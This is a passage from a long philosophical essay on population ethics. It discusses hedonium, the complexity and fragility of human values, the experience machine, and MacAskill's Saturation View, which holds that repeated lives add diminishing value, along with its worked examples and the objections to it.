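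States spend more on their own citizens than on needier foreigners, and few people think this is always wrong. Shulman and Bostrom warn that favouring humans over digital minds with equal or stronger moral claims may look, in hindsight, like earlier doctrines that justified oppression. This warning applies more strongly to someone who says that digital suffering doesn't count than to someone who only wants humanity to continue. A person can want humanity to continue without dismissing digital minds, just as a person can want a language to survive without feeling contempt for people who speak another.

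Another defence of human lives is that strange minds may be worth nothing. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Nobody would want a universe of such switches set to "pleasure", so satisfying something that works like a reward can't be enough. The writer proposes valuing experiences by how similar they are to human ones. If an American applied this rule strictly, using their own mind as the standard, they would count someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American, which the writer accepts very reluctantly. A commenter replies that a species without humour or friendship could use the same rule to dismiss ours. The rule seems better for judging which minds feel anything than for measuring how much their feelings matter.

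### Hedonium as a policy

For a hedonist, the arrangement of matter that maximises wellbeing is hedonium. Maximising wellbeing would therefore mean converting every star system into hedonium and keeping only the machinery needed to maintain it.

Whether that would be good even by a hedonist's standards depends partly on the price of pleasure compared with pain. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman lets H be the pleasure that a unit of energy produces as hedonium and D the pain that it produces as dolorium. The value of the future is then roughly

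H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium).

By default, Shulman expects that H = D. In animals, pain may well be stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, whereas no single meal adds nearly as many. But hedonium doesn't have to keep an animal alive, so a designer can make the pleasure as intense as the hardware allows. Shulman adds that our intuitions may be skewed because none of us has felt pleasure that intense. If he is right, a hedonist needs only moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and even weak benevolence could bring that about.

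One commenter objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may be a rarer and more orderly condition that takes more energy to maintain. Shulman answers that evolution linked pain to things going wrong in a body, and that artificial minds needn't have that link. Knutsson (2017) grants that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but questions the claim about energy. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that pleasure extreme enough to match extreme pain might not exist at all, because if we are mainly driven to satisfy needs, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content.

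Nobody can measure pleasure per joule even in a human brain, so H = D is a guess based on the lack of an obvious reason for a difference. The guess matters because if D were ten times H, one joule of dolorium for every ten of hedonium would bring the total to zero.

Hedonists might also make dolorium more likely. Another commenter suggests that a ruthless rival could threaten to create vast amounts of pain to extort resources, and that the threat would only work on people who cared about that pain. So the futures with the most hedonium may also have the highest risk of dolorium.

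### The case that human values are complex

Even if the hedonist's calculations are correct, most of us would feel that something had gone badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to explain why in *Complexity of value* (2016). He argues that no short set of instructions would lead a powerful AI to do what we want, unless the AI could keep learning from people.

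Yudkowsky begins with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether we value freedom, for example, only because it makes us happy, he looks for other ways of getting the happiness. Someone with little power to make people happy might well give them more freedom, but with unlimited power it would be more effective to set a large number of brains to maximum happiness. If you would still miss freedom in that case, you value it for its own sake.

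A hedonist can answer, perhaps correctly, that freedom and happiness go together so reliably in ordinary life that we keep wanting freedom even when we imagine being happy without it. The list is good evidence of what people say they value, but they might still settle on a shorter one after long reflection.

Yudkowsky also argues that the list can't be compressed. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and he says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened to 990 bytes. The true share is below 1 in 10²⁴, since ten bytes contain 80 bits. But this applies to random strings, and human values aren't random. Evolution and culture produced them, and many complicated things follow from a few rules. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central proof that every proposed simplification must fail. He also allows that a very simple program might find human values by repeatedly simulating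 the history of life, though this would take an unrealistic amount of computing and do terrible harm to the simulated creatures.

The thesis is compatible with a civilisation whose members can still object to things getting what it values, even if they never write those values down in full. The danger it describes comes from following short instructions such as "create the greatest total pleasure" or "create as many people as possible".

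### Three ways to lose almost everything

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving a few things out of an AI's instructions could make us lose nearly everything of value. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to describe worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. He claims this for more than one of the things we value, though not for all of them, and gives three examples.

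Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares all our values except our dislike of repetition, so it finds one wonderful experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making a great discovery, finding the perfect lover or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of this happens. It spends eternity feeling that it has done these things. The last mind has every human value except an interest in conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that no conscious being enjoys. Yudkowsky isn't certain that this last mind is possible.

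*In Praise of Boredom*, another of his 2009 essays, explains why we can't count on every intelligent being to get bored. Any being with a goal has some reason to look for better ways of achieving it, but the search uses resources and yields less and less, so eventually it's more efficient to stop and repeat the best method found so far. Only a being that wants novelty for its own sake will keep exploring, and trivial changes, such as different-coloured pixels in a video game, won't satisfy it.

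A universe where nobody feels anything seems worthless to nearly everyone, but repetition is more controversial. One reader of the boredom essay pointed out that plenty of people are content to do the same successful thing year after year. Another saw no reason not to become pure pleasure once we had met our obligations to others. The next section covers whether a repeated life loses value when someone else has already lived it.

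Yudkowsky says that *Value is Fragile* only states his conclusion, and that the full defence is spread over most of his earlier posts. The cases still show that "almost everything we value" and "almost all the value" can mean very different things.

### The experience machine

The mind that wants only the feeling of discovery resembles someone plugged into the device that Nozick (1974) imagines in *The Experience Machine*. The device could give you any experience you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If you worried about missing something, you could choose from a library of other people's lives. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

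Nozick then tries to remove possible reasons for refusing the experience machine. According to the *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, he adds a "transformation machine" that turns you into whatever kind of person you want to be, and a "result machine" that produces the effects you would have had on the world. He thinks we would refuse these too, because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

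People draw different lessons from the experience machine, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares the passage to a Rorschach test. The example shows well that most of us want more than pleasant experiences, but it is weaker evidence that anything else is good for us. You might refuse to plug in because you have children to look after, don't trust the machine, or like the life you have. One way to check for that last reason is to imagine finding out that your life so far has been a simulation. If you would hesitate to leave, part of your original refusal was attachment to what you knew.

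A person who plugs into Nozick's experience machine gives up real friends and projects, and may deceive herself about it, but hedonium never had friends or projects to give up. So someone could refuse the machine for herself and see nothing wrong with creating beings who are simply blissful. To object to hedonium on Nozick's grounds, she has to think that contact with reality makes a life better even for a mind that never had it and never missed it.

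### How the two goals do on these tests

A headcount maximiser will look for the cheapest thing that qualifies as a person. The table compares her with a hedonium maximiser.

| What might be lost | Headcount maximiser | Hedonium maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Lost, if copying one design is cheapest | Lost, if one experience gives the most pleasure per joule |
| Contact with reality | Lost, if it costs anything extra | Lost, for the same reason |
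| Consciousness | Kept only if the definition of a person requires it | Kept, if the designers are right about what produces it |

Maximising the number of people would preserve less of what humans care about than maximising wellbeing. Someone who counts people by how they behave may fill the universe with beings that feel nothing. Requiring that lives be worth living helps only a little, because a life of a few seconds of faint contentment would qualify. Hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at least contains something that nearly everyone thinks is good. But if its design relied on a mistaken theory of consciousness, it too could feel nothing.

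A total utilitarian with a richer theory of wellbeing would preserve more of what humans care about. If knowledge and friendship are good for people in themselves, she has to produce them too. She would still want them in their most efficient form. Shulman and Bostrom suggest breaking friendship down into parts such as loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, then reassembling them so that each mind can sustain more friendship. That might be wonderful, but people also care about things that aren't good for anyone in particular, such as a just distribution of goods or the survival of wild places. She would sacrifice these whenever doing so increased total wellbeing.

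Maximising total wellbeing would preserve what humans care about only if the theory of wellbeing already included those things. Using the wrong theory could lose a great deal of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that a universe of "happiness machines" loses nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter, while a universe of rich, striving lives is a huge waste if only pleasure matters.

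### When slightly different values come apart

Yudkowsky's cases involve minds that lack something human. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if the same reasoning applies to any small difference in values. The general claim is that if somebody optimises the world very hard for values slightly different from yours, the result will probably be worth little to you.

The supporting argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree on nearly all the options in ordinary life. A powerful optimiser searches far more options, including very strange ones, on which the two sets may disagree. If they do, the option that scores highest on one set is no better than a random option on the other, so anyone who thinks a random arrangement of matter is worthless should expect the same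 of the result.

Suppose Beth judges a life by its pleasure multiplied by its knowledge, and Carl judges it by pleasure alone. They rank lives the same way as long as resources always produce equal amounts of both. But if Carl can divide ten units of resources as he likes, he puts all ten into pleasure. The resulting life scores 0 on Beth's measure, while an even split would have scored 25.

But suppose Beth instead adds the square roots of the two amounts. Carl's choice then gives her about 3.2 out of a possible 4.5, or 70% of the value, even though he ignored half of what she cares about. So hard optimisation makes value fragile only if the goods also can't substitute for one another.

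The general argument could apply to humans as well as AI. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept a universe of bliss or of experience machines. If they still would after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy nearly all value. Two hedonists with slightly different definitions of the best possible pleasure may also each see the other's hedonium as wasted matter. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems agree about charity and theft because people designed them to fit such cases. Pushed to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might recommend singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

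The usual reply is that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has properly defended. Our brains are as tangled as the AI systems that worry Yudkowsky, and how we resolve conflicts between our desires also depends on small details. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even two people with identical characters would disagree about who should get them.

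Carlsmith doesn't accept the extreme conclusion. Taken far enough, it would mean that you couldn't trust even your own future self, because minor experiences might change your values. He thinks that many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and that much of the problem comes from an optimiser having unchecked power over everything. His argument also has several steps, and some are better supported than others.

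| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People value many things for their own sake | Lists such as Frankena's, and the failure of attempts to shorten them |
| No short rule captures these things | An analogy with random strings, and past failures |
| Losing certain single values ruins the future | Three imagined cases |
| Most small differences do the same | A sketch, which assumes that agreement breaks down at extremes |
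| Somebody will optimise the future that hard | Assumed |
| Humans would still differ after reflection | Unknown |

The fourth step looks weakest. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples are special ways of being "slightly different", because each removes an entire value. Someone who cares about friendship 5% less than you do also has slightly different values, but there is no obvious reason why her ideal universe should be friendless.

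Another good objection, from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, is that if powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad too, because each new person has somewhat different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The comparison works for people who trade with each other and can be outvoted, but it works less well for one person who controls everything, which is the situation where Carlsmith's argument is strongest.

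### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how a future could have most of what we care about and still lose most of its value. They treat a future's value as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is

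0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. Most of the loss comes from a single low factor. If four factors are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.1, their average is 0.74, but their product is 0.07. If all five were at 0.74, the product would be 0.22.

They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. One such problem can bring a life down close to the ordinary level, but it rarely makes the rest worthless. Somebody in constant pain may still be very glad of her friends. Multiplying the factors seems right for consciousness, without which the others mean little, but it's less convincing for a factor like diversity.

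The figure of 0.03 also depends on the other assumptions. With ten factors instead of five, it would be 0.001, and nobody knows how many factors there are or how to divide them. If the five factors always rose and fell together, perhaps because wise societies get most things right, the expected value would be about 0.17. If we averaged the factors instead of multiplying them, it would be 0.5. So the model illustrates how value could be fragile, but we shouldn't use it to estimate how much of the future we are likely to lose.

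The multiplicative model is too optimistic in one respect. Every factor is above zero, so every future counts as better than extinction. But a future could be worse than extinction if a civilisation spread suffering wildlife to other planets, ignored the misery of its digital minds or punished wrongdoers without limit. Letting all the factors go below zero doesn't fix this, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so a future that was both miserable and unfree could count as good.

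A better fix is to let only the balance of happiness over suffering range from −1 to 1, and to keep the other factors between 0 and 1. If every balance in its range is equally likely, half of futures are worse than extinction and the expected value is zero. If another factor is the share of the reachable universe that a civilisation uses, raising that share makes good futures better and bad ones worse by the same proportion.

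## Whether many similar lives are worth less than varied ones

Diversity was one of the factors in that model, and a civilisation that filled the universe with copies of its most efficient mind would have almost none. The repetition need not bore anyone, because no copy would remember the others. The harder question is whether a life adds less to the world because many others like it exist, even though it is just as good for the person living it.

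### Why most theories recommend copies

William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney think that many similar lives are worth less than varied ones. MacAskill wrote up their theory in *The Saturation View*, a draft that the research organisation Forethought put online in April 2026. The draft starts from the point that most theories of population imply that, given a fixed stock of resources, no population is better than one made up entirely of exact copies of a few beings. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Recommendation.

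The argument compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all copies of the best-off person in Variety. If three people stand in for the vast number, their wellbeing is 78, 79 and 80 in Variety, and 80 each in Homogeneity.

1. Raise everyone in Variety to 80 without changing anything else about them. Two people gain and nobody loses, so the world is better. Philosophers call this principle Pareto.
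2. The improved world and Homogeneity now both contain three people at 80. If only the number of people at each level matters, a principle called Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The total, average and critical-level views all accept both principles. Egalitarians have an extra reason to prefer Homogeneity, since it is perfectly equal.

Nobody has yet faced this choice, because real attempts to make people uniform have also made them miserable. Digital minds would change that. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* guesses that running another copy of an existing mind might take a ten-thousandth of the resources needed to create a new one, because the copies could share stored data.

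One reader of MacAskill's work points out that copies of one person would be badly off if wellbeing includes good relationships and those require people who differ from each other. The civilisation would then have to copy whole communities, or an improved Earth. That prospect is much less dismal, and it's not obvious that a universe of identical excellent Earths would be worse than a more varied one.

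### Is variety good in itself?

Forethought's draft describes a wonderful moment of falling in love that never happens anywhere, because all the resources went to another moment that was very slightly better. To MacAskill, this feels like a tremendous loss. He also thinks that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. If we should judge a world by imagining that we live every life in it, the same preference for variety ought to apply across lives.

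Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's post *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that anyone can really imagine repetition without boredom. If the wellbeing figures already include everything people lose from sameness, subtracting more for it counts the loss twice. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains the intuition that variety matters differently, by arguing that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways. On this account, variety is a condition for discovering value rather than an extra ingredient of it.

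Amnesia helps test whether repetition itself makes experiences less valuable, because it removes boredom without requiring us to imagine a new kind of mind. *Population ethics and the value of variety* describes eating the same ice cream twice with amnesia in between, which seems about twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have wasted her time. So repetition may matter for achievements and hardly at all for simple pleasures, in which case the objection to repetition would not apply to a universe of identical pleasures.

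The most direct objection, raised by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill, replying to readers of *The Saturation View*, accepts this. He says that variety is a fact about the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict version of the Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge apart from their benefits to people. He adds that when you choose a varied life, some moments are less good than the best moment would have been, but nobody can complain on those moments' behalf.

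MacAskill's point about nature and art is fair, though it will only persuade people who think such things have value of their own. His comparison with a single life is weaker, because somebody who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in a varied universe. He suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life, but he offers this as a poetic way of putting it.

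### One experience or two

Another reason for not wanting copies is that they might not have separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses the name Unification for the thesis that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. He defends the opposite thesis, Duplication, which holds that there are two experiences that feel exactly the same.

On Unification, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Every possible state of a human brain would then already exist somewhere, and nothing we did could create any pain or pleasure. Your brain might even stop producing experience because it had entered a state that had already occurred in a distant galaxy.

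Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification whom Bostrom found. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines you and a duplicate lying unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that the same person was in both places all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about persons, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, one for each brain, whoever they belong to.

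Duplication doesn't settle how much the extra experience is worth. In the comments on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, one participant asks whether people who care less about copies believe Unification, or whether they also hold the ethical view that two identical streams are not twice as valuable as one. The two claims have different implications for minds that are nearly identical.

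In a 2025 defence of the idea that value grows more slowly than population, one essayist draws on both. The essayist would pay for a computer to run an accurate simulation of them in a pleasant environment, but not for a second computer beside it running the same computation, because that would be like doubling every transistor on a chip to give its calculations more moral weight. If the second simulation differed slightly, say by preferring yellow shirts to blue ones, it would be worth something, and a bigger difference would make it worth more. Two identical simulations would also both be worth paying for if they were so far apart that different parts of the universe could observe them.

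The essayist applies this to whole populations. At first, extra people increase the total value more than proportionally, since a conversation takes two people and an advanced civilisation takes billions. Eventually, newcomers mostly live lives like those others have already lived. The essayist thinks we are nowhere near that point, but wouldn't say the same of a population in the quintillions.

Bostrom's analysis casts doubt on the transistor comparison. He agrees that there is only one mind even if every component is duplicated, as long as the signals rejoin after each step. But two separate computers could each carry on if the other received different inputs, and he thinks this independence is what makes them two minds. So someone can believe that doubling the transistors adds nothing and still believe that a second computer adds a second experience.

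| View | What an exact copy adds | What a copy with one trivial difference adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view with Duplication | As much as the original | As much as the original |
| Total view with Unification | Nothing | As much as the original |
| The 2025 essay | Nothing, if it runs alongside | A little |
| Saturation View | Almost as much, until there are very many | Almost as much, until there are very many |

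MacAskill considered basing his theory on Unification but decided against it, because the best future would then consist of a huge number of nearly identical lives that differed only in something like the colour of a background object. He doesn't think that kind of variety is worth having.

### How the Saturation View works

The theory applies to anything that can have a level of wellbeing, such as a life or an experience. Each belongs to a kind, which depends on qualities such as whether it is joyful or calm, what it represents and how complex it is, but not on how good it is. The kinds make up a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together.

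Forethought compares the landscape to a colour wheel under lights, where each spot on the wheel is a kind of experience. Creating a good experience sends current to the light above its spot and, more weakly, to the lights nearby. Extra current brightens a spot by less and less, and a spot's brightness has a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel.

In symbols, the strength of the current at a point s is

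I(s) = sum over all good experiences of wellbeing × κ(distance ÷ reach).

Here "distance" is how far the experience's kind is from s, and "reach" is how far its effect extends. The function κ falls from 1 at the experience's own kind to 0 at the edge of its reach. If κ falls in a straight line, an experience with wellbeing of 10 and a reach of 2 contributes 10 at its own kind, 5 at a distance of 1, and nothing at a distance of 2.

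A function φ that levels off then turns the current at each point, I(s), into a brightness between 0 and 1. Each point also has a cap, C(s), the most value that can come from it. The positive value of the world is the sum of C(s) × φ(I(s)) over the whole landscape. By default, the draft does the same for bad experiences and subtracts the result.

In a simplified example with no spillover between kinds, a kind with x units of wellbeing contributes x/(1+x), so each kind's contribution is capped at 1.

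| How 10 units of wellbeing are spread | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All in one kind | 10/11 | 0.91 |
| 5 in each of two kinds | 5/6 + 5/6 | 1.67 |
| 1 in each of ten kinds | 10 × 1/2 | 5 |

No amount of wellbeing in one kind can bring the value up to 1, so even a trillion units in one kind would be worth less than five units in each of two kinds.

Favouring variety lowers total wellbeing when some kinds of life are more efficient than others. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources and can create two kinds of life, one yielding two units of wellbeing per unit of resources and the other yielding one. On the total view, it should put everything into the efficient kind, which produces 200 units of wellbeing. If variety also counts, the best division in the simplified example gives about 42 units of resources to the efficient kind and 58 to the other. This produces about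 142 units of wellbeing, 29% less than the maximum.

One reader worried that the theory would favour giving extra resources to a lone tycoon because few people live like that. MacAskill replies that making someone richer or happier doesn't by itself create a new kind of life. He accepts that if it does lead to a very different life, the gain in variety can outweigh the inequality.

### How it blocks the repugnant conclusion

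The mere addition argument alternates between adding people and levelling everyone's wellbeing. Forethought uses a grid of nine kinds of life to show where this argument fails under the Saturation View. The middle square holds only lives with wellbeing below 0.01, which add no value to other squares. Better lives belong in the eight outer squares and add value to both their own square and its neighbours. Each square contributes at most 1, so the total value cannot exceed 9.

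1. Start with 10⁴⁹ people in each outer square, all with wellbeing of 10. The value is already very close to 9.
2. Make all of them slightly better off, and add 10¹⁰⁰ people at 0.001 in the middle. The world gets a tiny bit better, so the addition does no harm.
3. Level everyone's wellbeing. The average is now about 0.001, and lives that poor exist only in the middle square, so levelling would empty the outer eight.
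4. The result has a value below 1, however many people it contains, and is far worse than the starting point.

On this theory, therefore, levelling up the worse-off at the expense of the better-off is not always an improvement when it raises average welfare. It is still an improvement if everybody goes on living the same kind of life.

The grid protects less than it may seem to. A life at 0.02 belongs in the outer squares, so enough people at 0.02, spread over all eight, would be better than the original population at 10. The protection also requires the starting world to be enormous and varied. A commenter on MacAskill's replies in *The Saturation View* suggests that 10²⁰ barely good but distinct lives could still be better than ten million excellent ones. That seems right, because the Saturation View behaves much like the total view until populations become astronomically large. It rules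 out only the claim that every excellent population, however large and varied, is worse than some population of barely good lives.

Even this depends on assuming that barely good lives can brighten only a limited part of the landscape. Lammens calls that wishful thinking, since such lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways in his draft. First, some experiences, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely good form, whereas a bike ride can be anywhere from dull to wonderful. Second, he says the landscape can represent only the differences worth having, rather than similarity as a scientist would measure it, and that our dislike of the repugnant conclusion is evidence about which differences those are. The second defence builds the desired answer into the theory, so avoiding the repugnant conclusion no longer counts as independent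 support for it.

Lives that mix intense joy with nearly as much misery are a further problem for the theory, because they can be barely worth living however varied they are. According to a commenter on a forum copy of *The Saturation View*, enough such lives could make up for any amount of added suffering. MacAskill leans towards applying the theory to experiences instead of whole lives. He accepts that a huge population of these mixed lives could then be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, and doesn't find that repugnant.

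### Gambles on tiny probabilities

On the total view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good enough future is better than a guarantee of any particular utopia, because the prize can always be made larger. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The Saturation View avoids it because no prize can be worth more than the ceiling. If a guaranteed outcome has value V and the ceiling is M, it beats any gamble that has less than a V/M chance of winning and otherwise yields nothing. On the nine-square grid, a guaranteed world worth 6 is better than any such gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of winning.

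Forethought applies this to an argument for fanaticism made in small steps. Each step offers ten times as much wellbeing in return for a 0.1% chance of losing everything, which sounds like an excellent deal. After 50,000 steps, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². The table starts from one unit of wellbeing in a single kind and uses the function x/(1+x).

| Gambles taken | Wellbeing if all succeed | Chance of success | Expected value |
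|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.908 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.988 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.9959 |

The fourth gamble is a bad one, because by then more wellbeing of the same kind adds less value than the risk takes away. A total utilitarian would still take it and every later gamble, because each one multiplies expected wellbeing by 9.99.

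All this requires an upper limit on value, which diminishing returns alone don't provide. A reader of Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* asks why value shouldn't follow a logarithm, which grows ever more slowly but without limit. Large enough populations or prizes could then outweigh anything, so both problems would return. MacAskill answers that there are only so many valuable kinds of experience to realise. But that limits total value only if the value of each kind is also limited, which it wouldn't be under a logarithm.

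### When the worth of a life depends on strangers

In the simplified example, 10 units of a certain kind of life add 0.91 if nobody else has lived that kind, but only 0.0009 if aliens have already produced 100 units of it. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's post, finds it very hard to accept that a deep and happy life could add almost nothing because of strangers the person living it will never meet. We also can't find out what distant aliens are like, so we couldn't know how much our choices mattered.

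The Saturation View handles this better than the average view, on which every ancient Egyptian affects the value of having a child today. Under the Saturation View, only lives similar to the child's affect that value. If each life brightens a tiny part of the landscape, most small populations don't overlap, and their values add up. Forethought also expects brightness to grow almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are enormous numbers of near copies. MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times. Häberli replies that the repugnant conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so a theory designed to avoid that conclusion can't dismiss its own strange results as too remote to matter.

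The problem is harder to dismiss if the universe is infinite. Every kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, in which case nothing we did could increase the value of the world. Bostrom used almost the same case to argue against Unification. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a world. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include amounts greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, so that an extra happy life still makes an infinitely small improvement. That keeps the ranking sensible, but preventing a famine would then affect how two worlds rank only if their ordinary values were equal.

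### Small novelties and repeated suffering

Suppose one kind of bliss already has 1,000 units of wellbeing. Adding 1,000 more raises its contribution by 0.0005, from 0.9990 to 0.9995. A new pleasure of 0.001 units adds about 0.0010, twice as much. One reader's example is that giving one person the first M&M ever eaten could be better than giving any number of people perfect bliss, if that kind of bliss was already common enough.

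The gentler curve that MacAskill prefers would make such cases very rare. As an illustration, he suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit for one kind. A civilisation that had produced so much bliss would probably also have produced the experience of eating an M&M. Such cases remain possible in principle, and the draft admits that near the limit no fixed benefit, however large, is guaranteed to outweigh a small harm to somebody badly off.

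The problem is worse for suffering. If the badness of suffering levels off in the same way, then once enough similar torment exists, 1,000 more units of it could matter less than one faint new pleasure, even though others having felt the same pain makes it no milder for the victim. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

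The obvious remedy is to limit total goodness but not total badness. As on variable-value views that do this, enough bad lives would then outweigh any paradise, even if each was barely bad, and a tiny chance of vast suffering would override everything else. Alternatively, MacAskill could limit both but set the limit on badness much higher. Some collection of miserable lives, if large and varied enough, would then outweigh any possible amount of good, and he isn't sure whether that counts against the theory.

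His main reply is that any theory with a limit on badness faces a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can take a gamble that adds one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. A theory with a limit on badness can rank this gamble above doing nothing. The reply shows that the problem is widespread, but it will do little to persuade someone who would rather accept fanaticism about preventing suffering than treat a trillion tortured lives as making things hardly any worse.

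It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than repeated suffering. MacAskill has a weak intuition that it is, but many readers don't. He says the theory could treat all bad experiences as a single kind, which would make their variety irrelevant. Their total badness would still level off, so extra suffering would still count for little once there was already a lot.

### Choosing what counts as similar

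Nobody has drawn the landscape, and almost every result depends on its scale, which is how large a difference must be to count as something new. On a coarse scale, one life that included friendship, art, scholarship and adventure might cover most of what matters, and copying it forever would be fine. On a very fine scale, every trivial difference would count, so the civilisation could fill the universe with nearly identical people and still be adding variety.

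Cosmos Institute objects that a map fitted to a theorist's intuitions will just reproduce them, and that nobody can rank ways of life that people have yet to invent. Every theory in population ethics relies on some intuitions, but this one needs a great many. To calculate the value of a future, someone would have to decide how far apart any two experiences are, how far each one reaches, and how much each region can contribute.

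Applying the theory to whole lives would also create a practical problem, because it could favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when those with common lives were worse off and would benefit more. This is MacAskill's main reason for applying it to experiences instead, since eccentric and conventional people have many of the same experiences.

### How large a population it would favour

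At the present size of humanity, the Saturation View would favour extra happy people almost as strongly as the total view does. It starts to differ from the total view only when near copies become very numerous. The survey participants, by contrast, on average preferred a billion happy people to ten billion.

Forethought gives no ideal population, but some of its suggestions allow a rough calculation. MacAskill thinks that coming close to the best possible future would take trillions of trillions (at least 10²⁴) of different forms of life or experience. If one life of each form were enough, Bostrom's biological estimate implies that the Virgo Supercluster could produce 10²⁴ people in about ten centuries, and most of the reachable universe would not be needed.

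If each form instead needed 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its limit, as in MacAskill's illustration, the total would be 10⁶⁰. Reaching it would take a hundred trillion years at 10⁴⁸ simulated lives per century, the higher of the earlier estimates for the reachable universe. But if we count experiences lasting a second each instead of lives, a simulated century contains about three billion of them, and the same universe could reach 10⁶⁰ in some 30,000 years. The theory could therefore imply using anything from a small part of the reachable universe to all of it, depending on numbers that nobody knows how to choose.

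MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse humans could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because most of the possible good lives may belong to minds quite unlike ours. People choosing the best life for themselves might also settle on the same few lives. He compares variety to a public good, which everyone might want but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. People who valued variety would therefore have to agree to live differently from one another.

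## Whether value keeps growing with the resources used

The case for using the whole reachable universe depends on how much value each additional galaxy adds. On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used, so the ten-billionth galaxy adds as much as the first. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, however many resources are used. If that limit is low, a civilisation could nearly reach it using only the resources near home.

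On the total view, value grows in proportion to the resources used at large scales, because each region adds its own value whatever happens in the others. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out. On the Saturation View, value has an upper limit, though that limit may be very high.

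Value could also grow faster than resources, or more slowly but without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill set both possibilities aside. If value grew faster than resources, a large risk of extinction could be worth taking just to settle space slightly sooner. Slower growth without limit deserves more attention than they give it. Suppose the value of a civilisation with N people at any one time is log₁₀(1 + N). A civilisation of a hundred billion people would have a value of 11, and one of 10³³ people, the higher biological estimate for the reachable universe, would have a value of 33. A civilisation in one solar system could therefore achieve a third of the possible value, even though value never stops growing with population. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views are still fanatical in principle, but in this example no achievable outcome is more than three times as good as what the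 solar system offers.

### Common-sense utopia as a test

Common-sense utopia, a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, is a good test for all these views because it is excellent in every respect except size. Its people bargain instead of fighting wars, science keeps advancing, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the outlook of someone who mainly wants people to live the lives they choose easygoing liberalism. Someone with this outlook will think that the society achieves at least half the value that any future could.

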